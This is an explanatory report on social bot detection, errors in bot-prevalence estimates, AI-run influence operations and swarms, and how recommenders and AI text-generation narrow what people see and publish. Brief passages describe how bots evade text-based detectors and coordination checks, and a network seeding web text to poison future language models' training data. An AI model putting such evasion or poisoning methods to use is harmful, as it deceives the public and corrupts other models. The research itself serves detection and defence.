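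Simple rules can score well on some bot-detection datasets because of how the accounts were collected or labelled. In one widely used dataset, the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters and had all tweeted the word "earthquake", so a rule that checks only for this word classifies 98 per cent of the dataset correctly. In another, TwiBot-20, checking whether an account is verified gives 82 per cent accuracy, only five points below the best published detector. Its creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

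Bot-detection rules learned from some datasets often work poorly on others. Hays and colleagues trained a detector on nine of ten datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. In six of the ten tests, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bots and the share of humans it classified correctly) was between 52 and 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did better mainly where the datasets shared accounts or collection methods.

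A larger successor, TwiBot-22, covers a million users. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), its labels come from combining eight hand-crafted ones with the output of seven existing classifiers. A new detector can therefore score well on TwiBot-22 partly by repeating those classifiers' mistakes.

### How labelling errors change prevalence estimates

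Social scientists have mostly used Botometer to identify bots. This tool scores each Twitter account from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accounts that look more automated. Researchers choose a threshold and count every account above it as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, recorded the daily scores of 4,134 accounts for three months in 2019. They mostly chose accounts that were easy to classify, such as those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and self-declared bots.

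They then resampled these accounts to imitate a population with 15 per cent bots. At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, 41 per cent of the flagged accounts were human, and the tool missed about 80 per cent of the bots. In a population of 100,000, the tool would catch about 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and wrongly flag about 2,100 of the 85,000 humans. A researcher who counted flagged accounts would report that 5 per cent were bots, a third of the true figure. If there were no bots, the researcher would still report about 2.5 per cent.

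Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. Let *p* be the true share of bots, *r* the share of bots that the tool catches and *f* the share of humans that it wrongly flags. The flagged share *q* is

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

which gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With *q* = 5.1 per cent, *r* = 20 per cent and *f* = 2.5 per cent, the formula gives back roughly 15 per cent. If the researcher instead assumes that *f* is 3.5 per cent, the estimate falls to about 10 per cent. Changing the false-alarm rate by one percentage point therefore changes the estimate by a third, and error rates vary by more than one point between populations. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined the German politicians with the self-declared bots, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts were human.

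Scores also change over time. During the three months, 27 per cent of the self-declared bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once, so the result could depend on the day of the study. Botometer's developers later released a version that performed better, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought the problems with other languages and changing scores remained.

Published estimates also differ because they count different things:

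| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | False or spam accounts among Twitter's "monetizable" daily users, by the company's own figures |
| 9–15% | Active Twitter accounts with bot-like characteristics, as of 2017 |
| 9.9% | Bots among the Twitter followers of German parties |
| 19% | Tweets posted by bots during the 2016 US presidential election |
| About two-thirds | Tweets linking to popular websites that came from automated accounts, in a 2018 Pew Research Center study |
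| 43% | Automated accounts in one Twitter sample, where they wrote 52% of the posts |

The last figure comes from *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), which warns that bot detection is prone to substantial error. The Pew study used a Botometer threshold of 0.43 and the study of German parties used 0.76, so they would have classified many accounts differently even if they had looked at the same ones. Bots' share of tweets will also exceed their share of accounts if they post more often than people do.

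A better method is to add up the probabilities that each account is a bot, rather than classifying each one as bot or human. This gives a fair estimate for the whole group if the detector is calibrated, meaning that 30 per cent of the accounts to which it gives a probability of 0.3 really are bots. *BotPercent* (2023) notes that detectors built to judge single accounts are often poorly calibrated, and combines many of them with a correction for this. The correction still relies on labelled accounts, so it cannot remove errors in the labels.

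### Why language models make detection harder

Older detectors partly relied on bots being repetitive and clumsy. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) explains that bots using language models can keep changing their wording and behaviour, so detectors that rely on stable patterns become less accurate.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared two ways of detecting bots among 2,432 Twitter accounts. One used account data, such as the account's age and number of followers, and the other used the text of the profile and a sample tweet. The method using account data gave a random bot a higher bot score than a random human 97.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the method using text and 50% for guessing.

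Katyal then edited the bots' tweets to contain about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human tweets. The text detector's score fell from 0.842 on the test accounts to 0.785. It fell to 0.466 when Katyal directly shifted the text measurements toward human values. The account-data detector was unaffected because neither change touched the account data. Katyal did not use a language model to rewrite the tweets. Account data may work less well today because X now sells verification. In this old collection, 46 per cent of the humans were verified, compared with 1 per cent of the bots. Operators can also let accounts age or buy old ones.

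Platforms also look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that language models weaken this method too, because each account can have its own slang, picture and posting rhythm.

Language models can also help detect bots. The review *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports that they improved F1 scores on TwiBot-22 by up to 9 percentage points. The F1 score combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that get flagged. According to the review, however, overlap between training and test data can inflate such results.

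Discovering a botnet can depend heavily on its operator's carelessness, as it did with fox8. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that bots sometimes posted by accident. The search found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, many of which may have belonged to people. Following links to three suspicious websites then identified 1,140 accounts that were probably using ChatGPT. A simple filter for the phrase would have hidden the clue. Better-run networks are less likely to appear in such a search, so the known cases are probably not typical.

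### Bots and low-credibility articles in 2016 and 2017

The best-known evidence that automated accounts play a large role comes from *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018). From mid-May 2016 to the end of March 2017, they collected 13.6 million tweets linking to 389,569 articles from 120 sources that fact-checkers considered unreliable. The bots in this data predate fluent language models.

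In a random sample of the accounts sharing these articles, Botometer labelled 6 per cent as bots, using a threshold of 0.5. Those accounts had posted 31 per cent of the tweets. Among the most active accounts, 33 per cent were labelled as bots. The researchers checked whether Botometer gives higher scores to active accounts and concluded that this did not explain the result.

Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. They also tended to mention people with many followers. One account, for example, mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. People retweeted articles posted by bots as much as those posted by other people, and human sharing increased more than proportionally with bot sharing.

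Early bot activity matters for recommenders because an early lead can become permanent, as it did in the music-market experiments. But Shao and colleagues measured the timing only for the 1,000 most viral stories. A bot that automatically tweets every article from a website will also be early to share the ones that never spread. To show that early bots help an article go viral, researchers would have to compare similar articles with and without them, ideally by assigning the bots at random. The link between bot sharing and human sharing also doesn't show that bots cause people to share, because a sensational story may attract both.

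Shao and colleagues also removed accounts from the retweet network one by one to see how much low-credibility material would disappear. Removing the most influential accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, had the largest effect. Removing likely bots had the second-largest effect on the number of articles, most of which would have disappeared. This estimate assumes that people who retweeted a bot would not have found the article elsewhere.

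Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer (2020), in *Prevalence of Low-Credibility Information on Twitter During the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found that bots posted and amplified links to unreliable sources early in the pandemic, but that accounts likely run by humans produced most of the volume.

### Who saw the posts and whether they changed their minds

Bots' share of tweets can be far larger than their share of views. Suppose bots post 31 of every 100 tweets about a story and 50 people see each one, while people post the other 69 and 500 people see each of those. The bots' tweets then account for 1,550 of 36,050 views, or about 4 per cent.

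Three studies suggest that earlier automated accounts had limited visibility or direct influence. Pescetelli and colleagues cite González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), who found that verified human accounts were significantly more visible than unverified accounts during political events. This casts doubt on whether bots were central to the coverage, although visibility is not the same as influence and many unverified accounts belong to people.

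The other two studies are about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert accounts on American social media. Bail and colleagues (2020) tried to measure whether contact with these accounts changed people's opinions. According to Pescetelli and colleagues, the people who interacted with highly partisan accounts mostly already held strong views on the same side. Their views could not become much more extreme, which may explain why the accounts persuaded so few of them.

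Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues summarise the study as finding that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, and as detecting no effects on opinions or turnout. If 1,000 users together saw the agency's posts 1,000 times, ten of them would have seen 70 posts each on average, and the other 990 about 0.3 each.

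Neither study isolates the effect of bots, because people ran many of the Russian accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also point out that the agency wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, and questions about candidates or policies might not detect such effects. Still, the findings are strong reasons not to infer persuasion from the number of posts.

Shao and colleagues measured sharing rather than changes of opinion, so these findings do not contradict theirs. A small group of accounts can post a large share of the links to unreliable articles and get some people to repost them without changing most voters' opinions.

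Studies that compare people with more and less direct exposure also cannot rule out influence through the recommender. If the Russian accounts' likes had caused Twitter's software to show everyone angrier posts, comparing people who had seen many Russian posts with people who had seen none would not have revealed the effect, because both groups' feeds would have changed.

### Accounts run by language models

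In a 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm by five properties. Its agents keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. While a conventional botnet repeats a slogan on a schedule, a swarm could join a cycling forum, talk about gear ratios for months, and bring up an election only after the other users had come to know its agents.

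The article predicts several kinds of harm. Swarms could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, harass people until they leave public life, or run millions of small experiments to find out which messages work. They could also fill the web with text meant to end up in the training data of future language models, which the article suggests a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda is already trying to do. It says these harms depend on how platforms rank posts and what they reward. Language models have changed strongly held beliefs in laboratory experiments, but participants pay attention to conversations that they might scroll past on X.

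In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in October that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They divide such operations into four levels. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct a set of invented personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets based on the response, with less supervision. At the fourth, agents also revise their own intermediate goals.

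Investigators have documented the first two levels many times:

- **A Russian bot farm.** In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to an AI-enhanced network.
- **Influence for hire.** Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes a commercial operation with more than 100 personas on Facebook and X, which interacted with thousands of real accounts. Its operators used Claude to make decisions about timing as well as to write.
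- **Chinese campaigns about American technology.** OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One wrote comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. The full *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions, and that invented personas encouraged a real influencer's criticism of the United States.
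- **False fronts.** OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Iranian one placed nearly 100 articles in real media outlets under fake bylines, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). The Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to update their bosses, as Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

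The third level may have begun. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) relays a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to create accounts, post and coordinate their activity with limited human input. This automation has been observed, but it does not show that the agents learned from people's reactions or changed anyone's mind, and the fourth level remains a forecast.

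Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to be a more immediate danger than fully automated campaigns, with people supplying local knowledge and trusted accounts. Their examples come from Africa, where a shortage of data makes language models perform worse in many local languages than in English. This limits fully automated campaigns, but an operator can get around it by hiring a local speaker. The same shortage also weakens the software meant to detect these campaigns.

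Takedown reports show more about what operators do than about how many people they reach. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that in August 2026 X announced it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which were posting content against AI. The larger figure measures the size of the network, and most of its accounts had nothing to do with the anti-AI campaign. Nobody can calculate the share of bots that X caught without knowing how many it missed. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say that companies have mixed incentives, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures behind their revenue.

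OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation in which some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. Operations that generate text with AI therefore still need an audience, though a network could gain one by patiently building up popular accounts. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

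People can also overestimate the role of bots. After strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting the German party AfD, the MAGA movement and Reform UK had gone silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined the claims and found no notable decline. This removes one popular piece of evidence for large numbers of bots, though it doesn't prove that there were few, since they may have run on other servers.

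### What a field test of the recommender route would need

None of these field studies isolates the effect these accounts have on what the recommender shows people. Shao and colleagues observed sharing, the studies of Russian accounts covered direct contact, and the takedown reports describe operators. In their 2022 paper on the one-bot simulation, Pescetelli and colleagues called this causal path previously unexplored. In the operation that encouraged a real influencer, if fake comments raised the influencer's ranking, people could have seen more of the influencer's posts without ever encountering a fake account.

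A test would need the same logs as any study of the feedback loop, plus a record of which accounts the platform suspected of being automated and how confident it was. The platform could then compare feeds from a recommender trained on the full log with feeds from one trained without the suspected bots' activity. Both versions would have to rank the same candidate posts, excluding the bots' own, so that the bots' effect on the model isn't confused with the effect of removing their posts. The platform would also have to remove the bots' likes from any live counts that help decide which posts become candidates, or examine that effect separately.

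Errors in bot detection make the result harder to interpret. At the error rates in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's simulation, four in ten of the removed accounts would be human and most bots would remain. Removing many active people also changes the data a recommender learns from. The platform should therefore repeat the removal with equally active accounts that it is confident are human. Suppose angry posts make up 20 per cent of cyclists' feeds now, 16 per cent without the suspected bots and 19 per cent without the matched humans. The bots' activity would then account for about 3 percentage points, rather than 4.

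Recomputed feeds show what people would have seen at one moment, but not how they would have responded or what the system would have learned next. To measure these later effects, the platform could randomly assign users to one version of the feed or the other for several months and survey their opinions. The two groups would still influence each other through their posts, so it would be better to randomly assign whole communities that have little contact with each other.

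Large takedowns offer an easier test. When a platform suspends 200,000 accounts, their posts disappear at once, but what the recommendation model learned from them remains until the model is retrained. Researchers could follow users who had never seen a post by the suspended accounts or by anyone who had interacted with them. If these users' feeds changed only after the retraining, and changed most in communities where the bots had been most active, the recommender would be the likely cause. The test would not work if the platform retrained the model continuously or kept the bots' old activity in its training data.

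Outside researchers can do only part of this, because they lack users' engagement records. Volunteers could record their feeds before and after a takedown, but researchers would still need the company to tell them which accounts it removed and when it retrained the model.

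## How ranking and text-generating AI change what is published

A recommender can only show posts that somebody has published, so what people see can narrow before any software assembles a feed. Suppose Maya's photographs of racing bicycle frames usually get 20 likes, and a complaint she posts about drivers gets 300. She starts posting more complaints and fewer photographs. Ana, who follows Maya, then sees more complaints and fewer photographs too, even though her feed is chronological.

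Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes ranking by engagement as a "selection environment" for messages. Ranking rewards some posts, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Clementson uses this to explain how ranking could do serious harm even though experiments on readers' attitudes have had mixed results. The article is a commentary rather than a study, but it identifies an effect that such experiments would miss. If researchers switch half their participants to a chronological feed, both halves still see posts by authors who have spent years learning what ranking rewards.

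Small differences in attention can add up to a large change in what people publish, even if nobody's opinions change. Suppose one in five posts about cycling is angry, angry posts get 20 per cent more attention than calm ones, and each month's mix of new posts matches how attention was divided among the previous month's posts. The ratio of angry to calm posts then grows by a factor of 1.2 each month, from 0.25 to about 1.55 after ten months, when 61 per cent of posts are angry. Real authors respond less mechanically, since many post for reasons that have little to do with attention.

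### What authors learn from engagement

Posts about the opposing political side get more shares than posts about the author's own side. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found this in 2.7 million observations from the Facebook and Twitter accounts of news media and politicians. Language about the other side was associated with a rise in shares 4.8 times as large as the rise for negative language and 6.7 times as large as the rise for moral-emotional language. Because readers do the sharing, authors would have some incentive to write such posts even without ranking. But Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking showed people more hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, which strengthens that incentive.

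Authors also get a distorted picture of how people react. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) point out in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* that platforms display counts of likes and reposts but rarely counts of negative reactions. Suppose a moderate post gets 10 likes and annoys 2 people, while an extreme one gets 12 likes and annoys 20. An author who sees only likes will conclude that the extreme post did better. When the researchers simulated authors who learn from feedback, opinions were generally more extreme if negative counts were hidden. They used Twitter data and several online experiments to support the model's main assumptions and test its predictions. They suggest that showing negative reactions could limit extreme posts under certain conditions.

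X ranks posts by a weighted score that subtracts points for predicted reports and similar reactions. An extreme post may therefore reach fewer people and get fewer likes. This gives its author some negative feedback, but the author cannot tell whether the post offended or bored people.

Authors adapt to ranking, as YouTube's misleading thumbnails showed. X's labels for posts that fish for replies also suggest this. It is harder to show that ranking has changed the whole supply of posts, because news events and the mix of users change at the same time. X's cut to the weight of replies in August 2026 offers a possible test. Researchers could check whether people who post on both X and another platform began fishing for replies less on X but not on the other platform.

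### Writing with the same assistant

Language models can make published work more alike even when nobody is trying to increase engagement. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

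Access to one AI-generated idea raised ratings of a story's novelty by 5.4 per cent and of its usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable it was, by 3.7 per cent. With access to five ideas, the increases were 8.1 and 9.0 per cent. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, while the most creative gained little.

Doshi and Hauser compared the stories by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They calculated cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and multiplied it by 100. Stories by writers with access to one AI idea were 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in their group than stories written without AI. The difference was 0.72 points for writers with access to five. The effect was statistically clear but modest, at about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of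 scores among stories written without AI. The AI-assisted stories were also about 5 per cent more similar to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed close to the starting point they were given.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer gets a better story by accepting AI help, but the collection of stories becomes less varied. A writer who refuses help keeps the collection more varied but gives up the improvement to their own story.

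Other studies have found the same split. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites a study in which people using a language model individually had ideas as varied as other people's, but their ideas were significantly less varied across the group. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Riedl and Bogert found the same effect in chess, where 52,000 players who used AI analysis played better but converged on similar openings.

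AI can make a single work more varied. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories people wrote without AI combined an average of 3.45 genres, compared with 4.07 in the group that left the most creative work to the AI. If every writer's story mixes the same four genres, the collection becomes less varied even though each story is more varied.

### Sameness within and between models

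Using different models may not make writing much more varied, because their responses are often similar. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each from each of 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the same company produced the same motto word for word.

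The paper compares these figures with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request would be more similar than that even if they expressed different ideas, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter reference point, the similarity between responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but the original reference point exaggerates how much.

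The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and Chai's team described the responses as two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. When Schaeffer and Miranda's team had a language model label 2,150 responses from the original project, 90 per cent compared time to a river, 3 per cent mentioned weaving, and the rest used many other images. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, although the responses were even more concentrated than two equal clusters would have been. Time also drew some of the least varied responses of the twelve topics that the critics tested.

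Neither study shows that the models' responses are less varied than people's. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot, but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### When AI help adds variety

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 story plots from ten different AI personas. Stories written with these plots were as varied as stories people wrote alone, and there was some evidence that they were more varied when writers received a single plot. The paper suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same assistant with the same instructions, rather than from language models themselves.

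Rewording a request adds less variety to a model's ideas than it first appears to. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, wording the request in six different ways. When they told the models to write as a poet with startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the responses' embeddings rose from 44 to 120. Yet the effective number of ideas, calculated from their entropy, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea did fall from 48 per cent of classifiable responses to about 35 per cent, but much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

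Results can also change over time, so a short study can reach a different conclusion from a longer one. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed networks of people, AI agents, or both through repeated rounds of story writing. The AI-only networks wrote the most varied stories at first, but their stories became less varied over time. The mixed networks started at about the same level as the human-only networks and ended with the most variety.

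These experiments mostly cover short creative tasks and a few ways of working. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that research in the field relies on a small number of fixed set-ups, which makes it hard to predict which designs preserve variety. Most people probably do not rotate among ten personas, so the results with a single assistant seem closer to ordinary use.

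### How much online text is machine-written

The effect on the whole web depends on how much text people now write with AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that models had written or edited text on about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages by August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, going back to 2019, and corrected for detectors' false alarms and misses.

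Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33 per cent for pages only in English, although both teams applied the same detector, Open Pangram, to the same web archive. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human pages, about its rate before ChatGPT, the formula for correcting bot counts implies that it would have to catch only 28 per cent of AI pages to turn a true 33 per cent into a measured 10. Missed pages might explain part of the gap, but the teams probably also used different criteria. Visokay and colleagues include text that a model has revised and leave out very short pages, while Bestvater and colleagues count pages with "significant signs" of AI.

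Estimates for new pages are higher because the web still contains a great deal of old text:

- **Dated English pages.** Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, found a publication date in the code of only 10 to 15 per cent of pages, and these may not be typical.
- **New English websites.** Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified about 35 per cent as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.
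- **New English articles.** The marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI had primarily written 49.9 per cent of them in the first quarter of 2026, as Search Engine Journal reports.

People probably encounter less AI text than these shares suggest. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by PageRank and found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least-linked group but 11.6 per cent in the most-linked one. That top group has about 900 sites, but someone following links at random would spend 30 per cent of their time on them. Only about 6 per cent of pages on government and university sites have AI text.

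Dolezal and colleagues studied whether the web was becoming more uniform. AI pages were 33 per cent more similar to each other in meaning than other pages, and months with more AI text had more similar pages overall. But both groups were extremely varied, with similarity scores of 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for the others. AI pages might be more alike because people use AI mainly for certain subjects, such as product marketing, rather than because it gives them the same ideas. The researchers found no statistically significant loss of stylistic variety, although 83 per cent of the Americans they surveyed tended to believe that individual styles were disappearing. Bestvater and colleagues found that some writing habits were spreading. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, use of the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction nearly tripled between early 2023 and early 2026, to about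 two uses per 10,000 words.

Crawled web pages are also a major source of training text for new models, so the output of earlier models, once published online, can shape later ones, much as a recommender trains on clicks it helped to produce.

### More articles with fewer ideas

The number of articles can grow while the variety of ideas falls. Suppose 100 people each write an article about how to get more people cycling, with five articles on each of 20 ideas. Others then use language models to write 900 more, all on just three of those ideas. The articles still cover 20 ideas, but the effective number of ideas, which accounts for how evenly the articles are spread, has dropped from 20 to fewer than five. A reader who picks 50 articles at random will find about four on the other 17 ideas, compared with about 42 before.

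A recommender can make rare ideas harder to find even if it doesn't favour AI text. X's candidate pool holds a few thousand posts regardless of how many are published, so if retrieval finds new AI-generated articles as easily as older articles, the new ones displace most of the rare ideas before ranking starts. Better retrieval could still find a rare article for someone who would like it.

Rare ideas disappear only if the people who had them stop publishing them, for instance because they start using the same assistant. AI might also bring in new ideas, since it helps people publish who otherwise might not, such as those who find writing difficult or are not fluent in a language. Researchers cannot distinguish between these cases by counting AI-generated pages. They would need to know what the same people would have written without AI, if anything.

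### Sources in AI search

A traditional search engine lists links, and readers choose which to open. An AI search engine writes an answer from pages it retrieves and cites some of them, so it selects the information as well as the sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that some AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 websites per response, compared with 10.3 pages from 7.3 websites in traditional search. Overall, however, every AI engine in the study spread its citations slightly more evenly across websites than traditional search did.

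AI engines also choose different sites. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared Google's ordinary results with OpenAI's Search GPT and with AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its results.

| | Google results | AI Overviews | Search GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with a citation or link to Wikipedia | 81% | 28% | 49% |
| Share of sources from social platforms | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |

AI Overviews shared 68 of their 100 most common websites with Google's results, while Search GPT shared only 25. Social platforms were nearly absent, which matters for variety because forums often carry experiences that publishers do not cover. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found a similar gap for product questions, where AI search mostly cited reviewers and other third-party publishers. The share of social sources varies by engine, however. They made up 31 per cent of Perplexity's citations and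 about 7 per cent of ChatGPT's in a marketing firm's figures from January 2026, cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026).

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that AI search significantly broadens the range of sources. It found that 89 per cent of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the million most popular, compared with 81 to 86 per cent for five AI systems. Fewer than half of the links in AI Overviews appeared in Google's top ten. However, little overlap shows only that the sources are different, not that there are more of them. Someone who uses both kinds of search will probably see more sources, but someone who switches from one to the other may not. Drawing on less popular sites could also bring up more machine-written pages, which are most common on sites with few links.

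Traditional search results are not particularly varied either. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites several audits in which a few popular outlets dominated the news in these results, whatever the user's identity or settings. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for citations by four AI engines, which shows some concentration. Without the same measure for traditional search, the figure cannot show whether AI increased concentration.

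The risk of sameness may be greatest for obscure subjects. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) put 1,000 questions, such as "Best reviewed airlines this season", to Google and four AI systems. It found that the AI systems relied on concentrated, shared sources for niche companies and products, so switching from one to another would give the reader much the same information. Sources from outside Google's top results also aren't necessarily better. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), AI Overviews on medical questions cited 44 per cent of the pages in Google's top five, and relied more on commercial health publishers and less on academic health systems and government services.

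Publishers are already adapting to these systems through generative engine optimisation, which means writing pages so that AI engines will feature them in answers. Clementson's argument applies here too, because a website that rewrites its pages to suit an AI engine changes them for every visitor.

Citations are only an indirect measure of what readers learn. Someone who reads an AI answer and opens no links has read one text, however many websites it cites. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* therefore also compared the concepts that different engines covered. For a question about the cause of the boxer Ricky Hatton's death, a version of GPT that determined when to search the web left out some of the available information.

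## How much of the narrowing comes from people's own choices

People can narrow what they see without help from software. They make friends with people like themselves, choose news outlets they agree with and skip whatever annoys them. The main rival to the deterministic explanation is that recommenders mostly follow these choices. If so, a narrow feed reflects its user's habits, and different software would not widen it much.

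### Narrow news diets without a recommender

Television is a useful comparison because a channel shows every viewer the same programmes. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) analysed billions of browsing and viewing events from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that 17 per cent of Americans had partisan-segregated news diets through television, compared with roughly 4 per cent online. Television's larger news audience may explain part of the difference, but millions of people evidently found a one-sided channel without a personalised feed.

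Online, most people's political news also comes mainly from one camp. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* sorts outlets in Europe and the US into left, centre and right, and measures variety by Simpson's index:

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of a person's political news that comes from camp *i*, so *D* is the chance that two randomly chosen items come from different camps. If 75 per cent comes from one camp and the rest is split evenly between the other two, *D* is 1 − (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²) = 0.41. The averages ranged from about 0.4 in Spain to less than 0.2 in the US, where one camp supplied around 90 per cent. The Spanish figure includes visits as short as three seconds, while the American one includes only visits of at least two minutes. People seem to glance at a wider range of news than they read. The dominant camp can be the centre, so a low *D* does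 not necessarily mean that someone reads mostly partisan news.

Search engines and social feeds lead people to some of this news, so the figures do not isolate the effect of people's own choices. Older evidence comes closer to doing so. Roth notes that researchers had already observed clusters of like-minded blogs in 2005, and attributes them to people's preference for people like themselves, with no recommender involved.

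In a 2025 simulation by Larooij and Törnberg, echo chambers and concentrated attention arose without a ranking algorithm. For example, suppose Tom reads a chronological feed of ten accounts that support cycle lanes and ten that oppose them. Each month he unfollows the opponent who annoyed him most and follows a new supporter whom one of the other supporters has reposted. After five months he follows 15 supporters and 5 opponents. Attention also concentrates because accounts with many followers get more reposts, which bring them still more followers. A simulation like this cannot show how much ranking adds to echo chambers on a real platform.

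### Data, mathematics and people

Hosanagar and Miller (2020), in *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?*, trace a recommendation system's results to its data, the mathematics of its algorithm and the people who respond to it. They apply this to a 2015 study of 10.1 million American Facebook users by Facebook's own researchers, which measured how much of the news at each stage came from a political perspective other than the user's.

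| News from another perspective | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If users got news from random Facebook users | nearly 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | 22% | 34% |
| Clicked | 21% | 30% |

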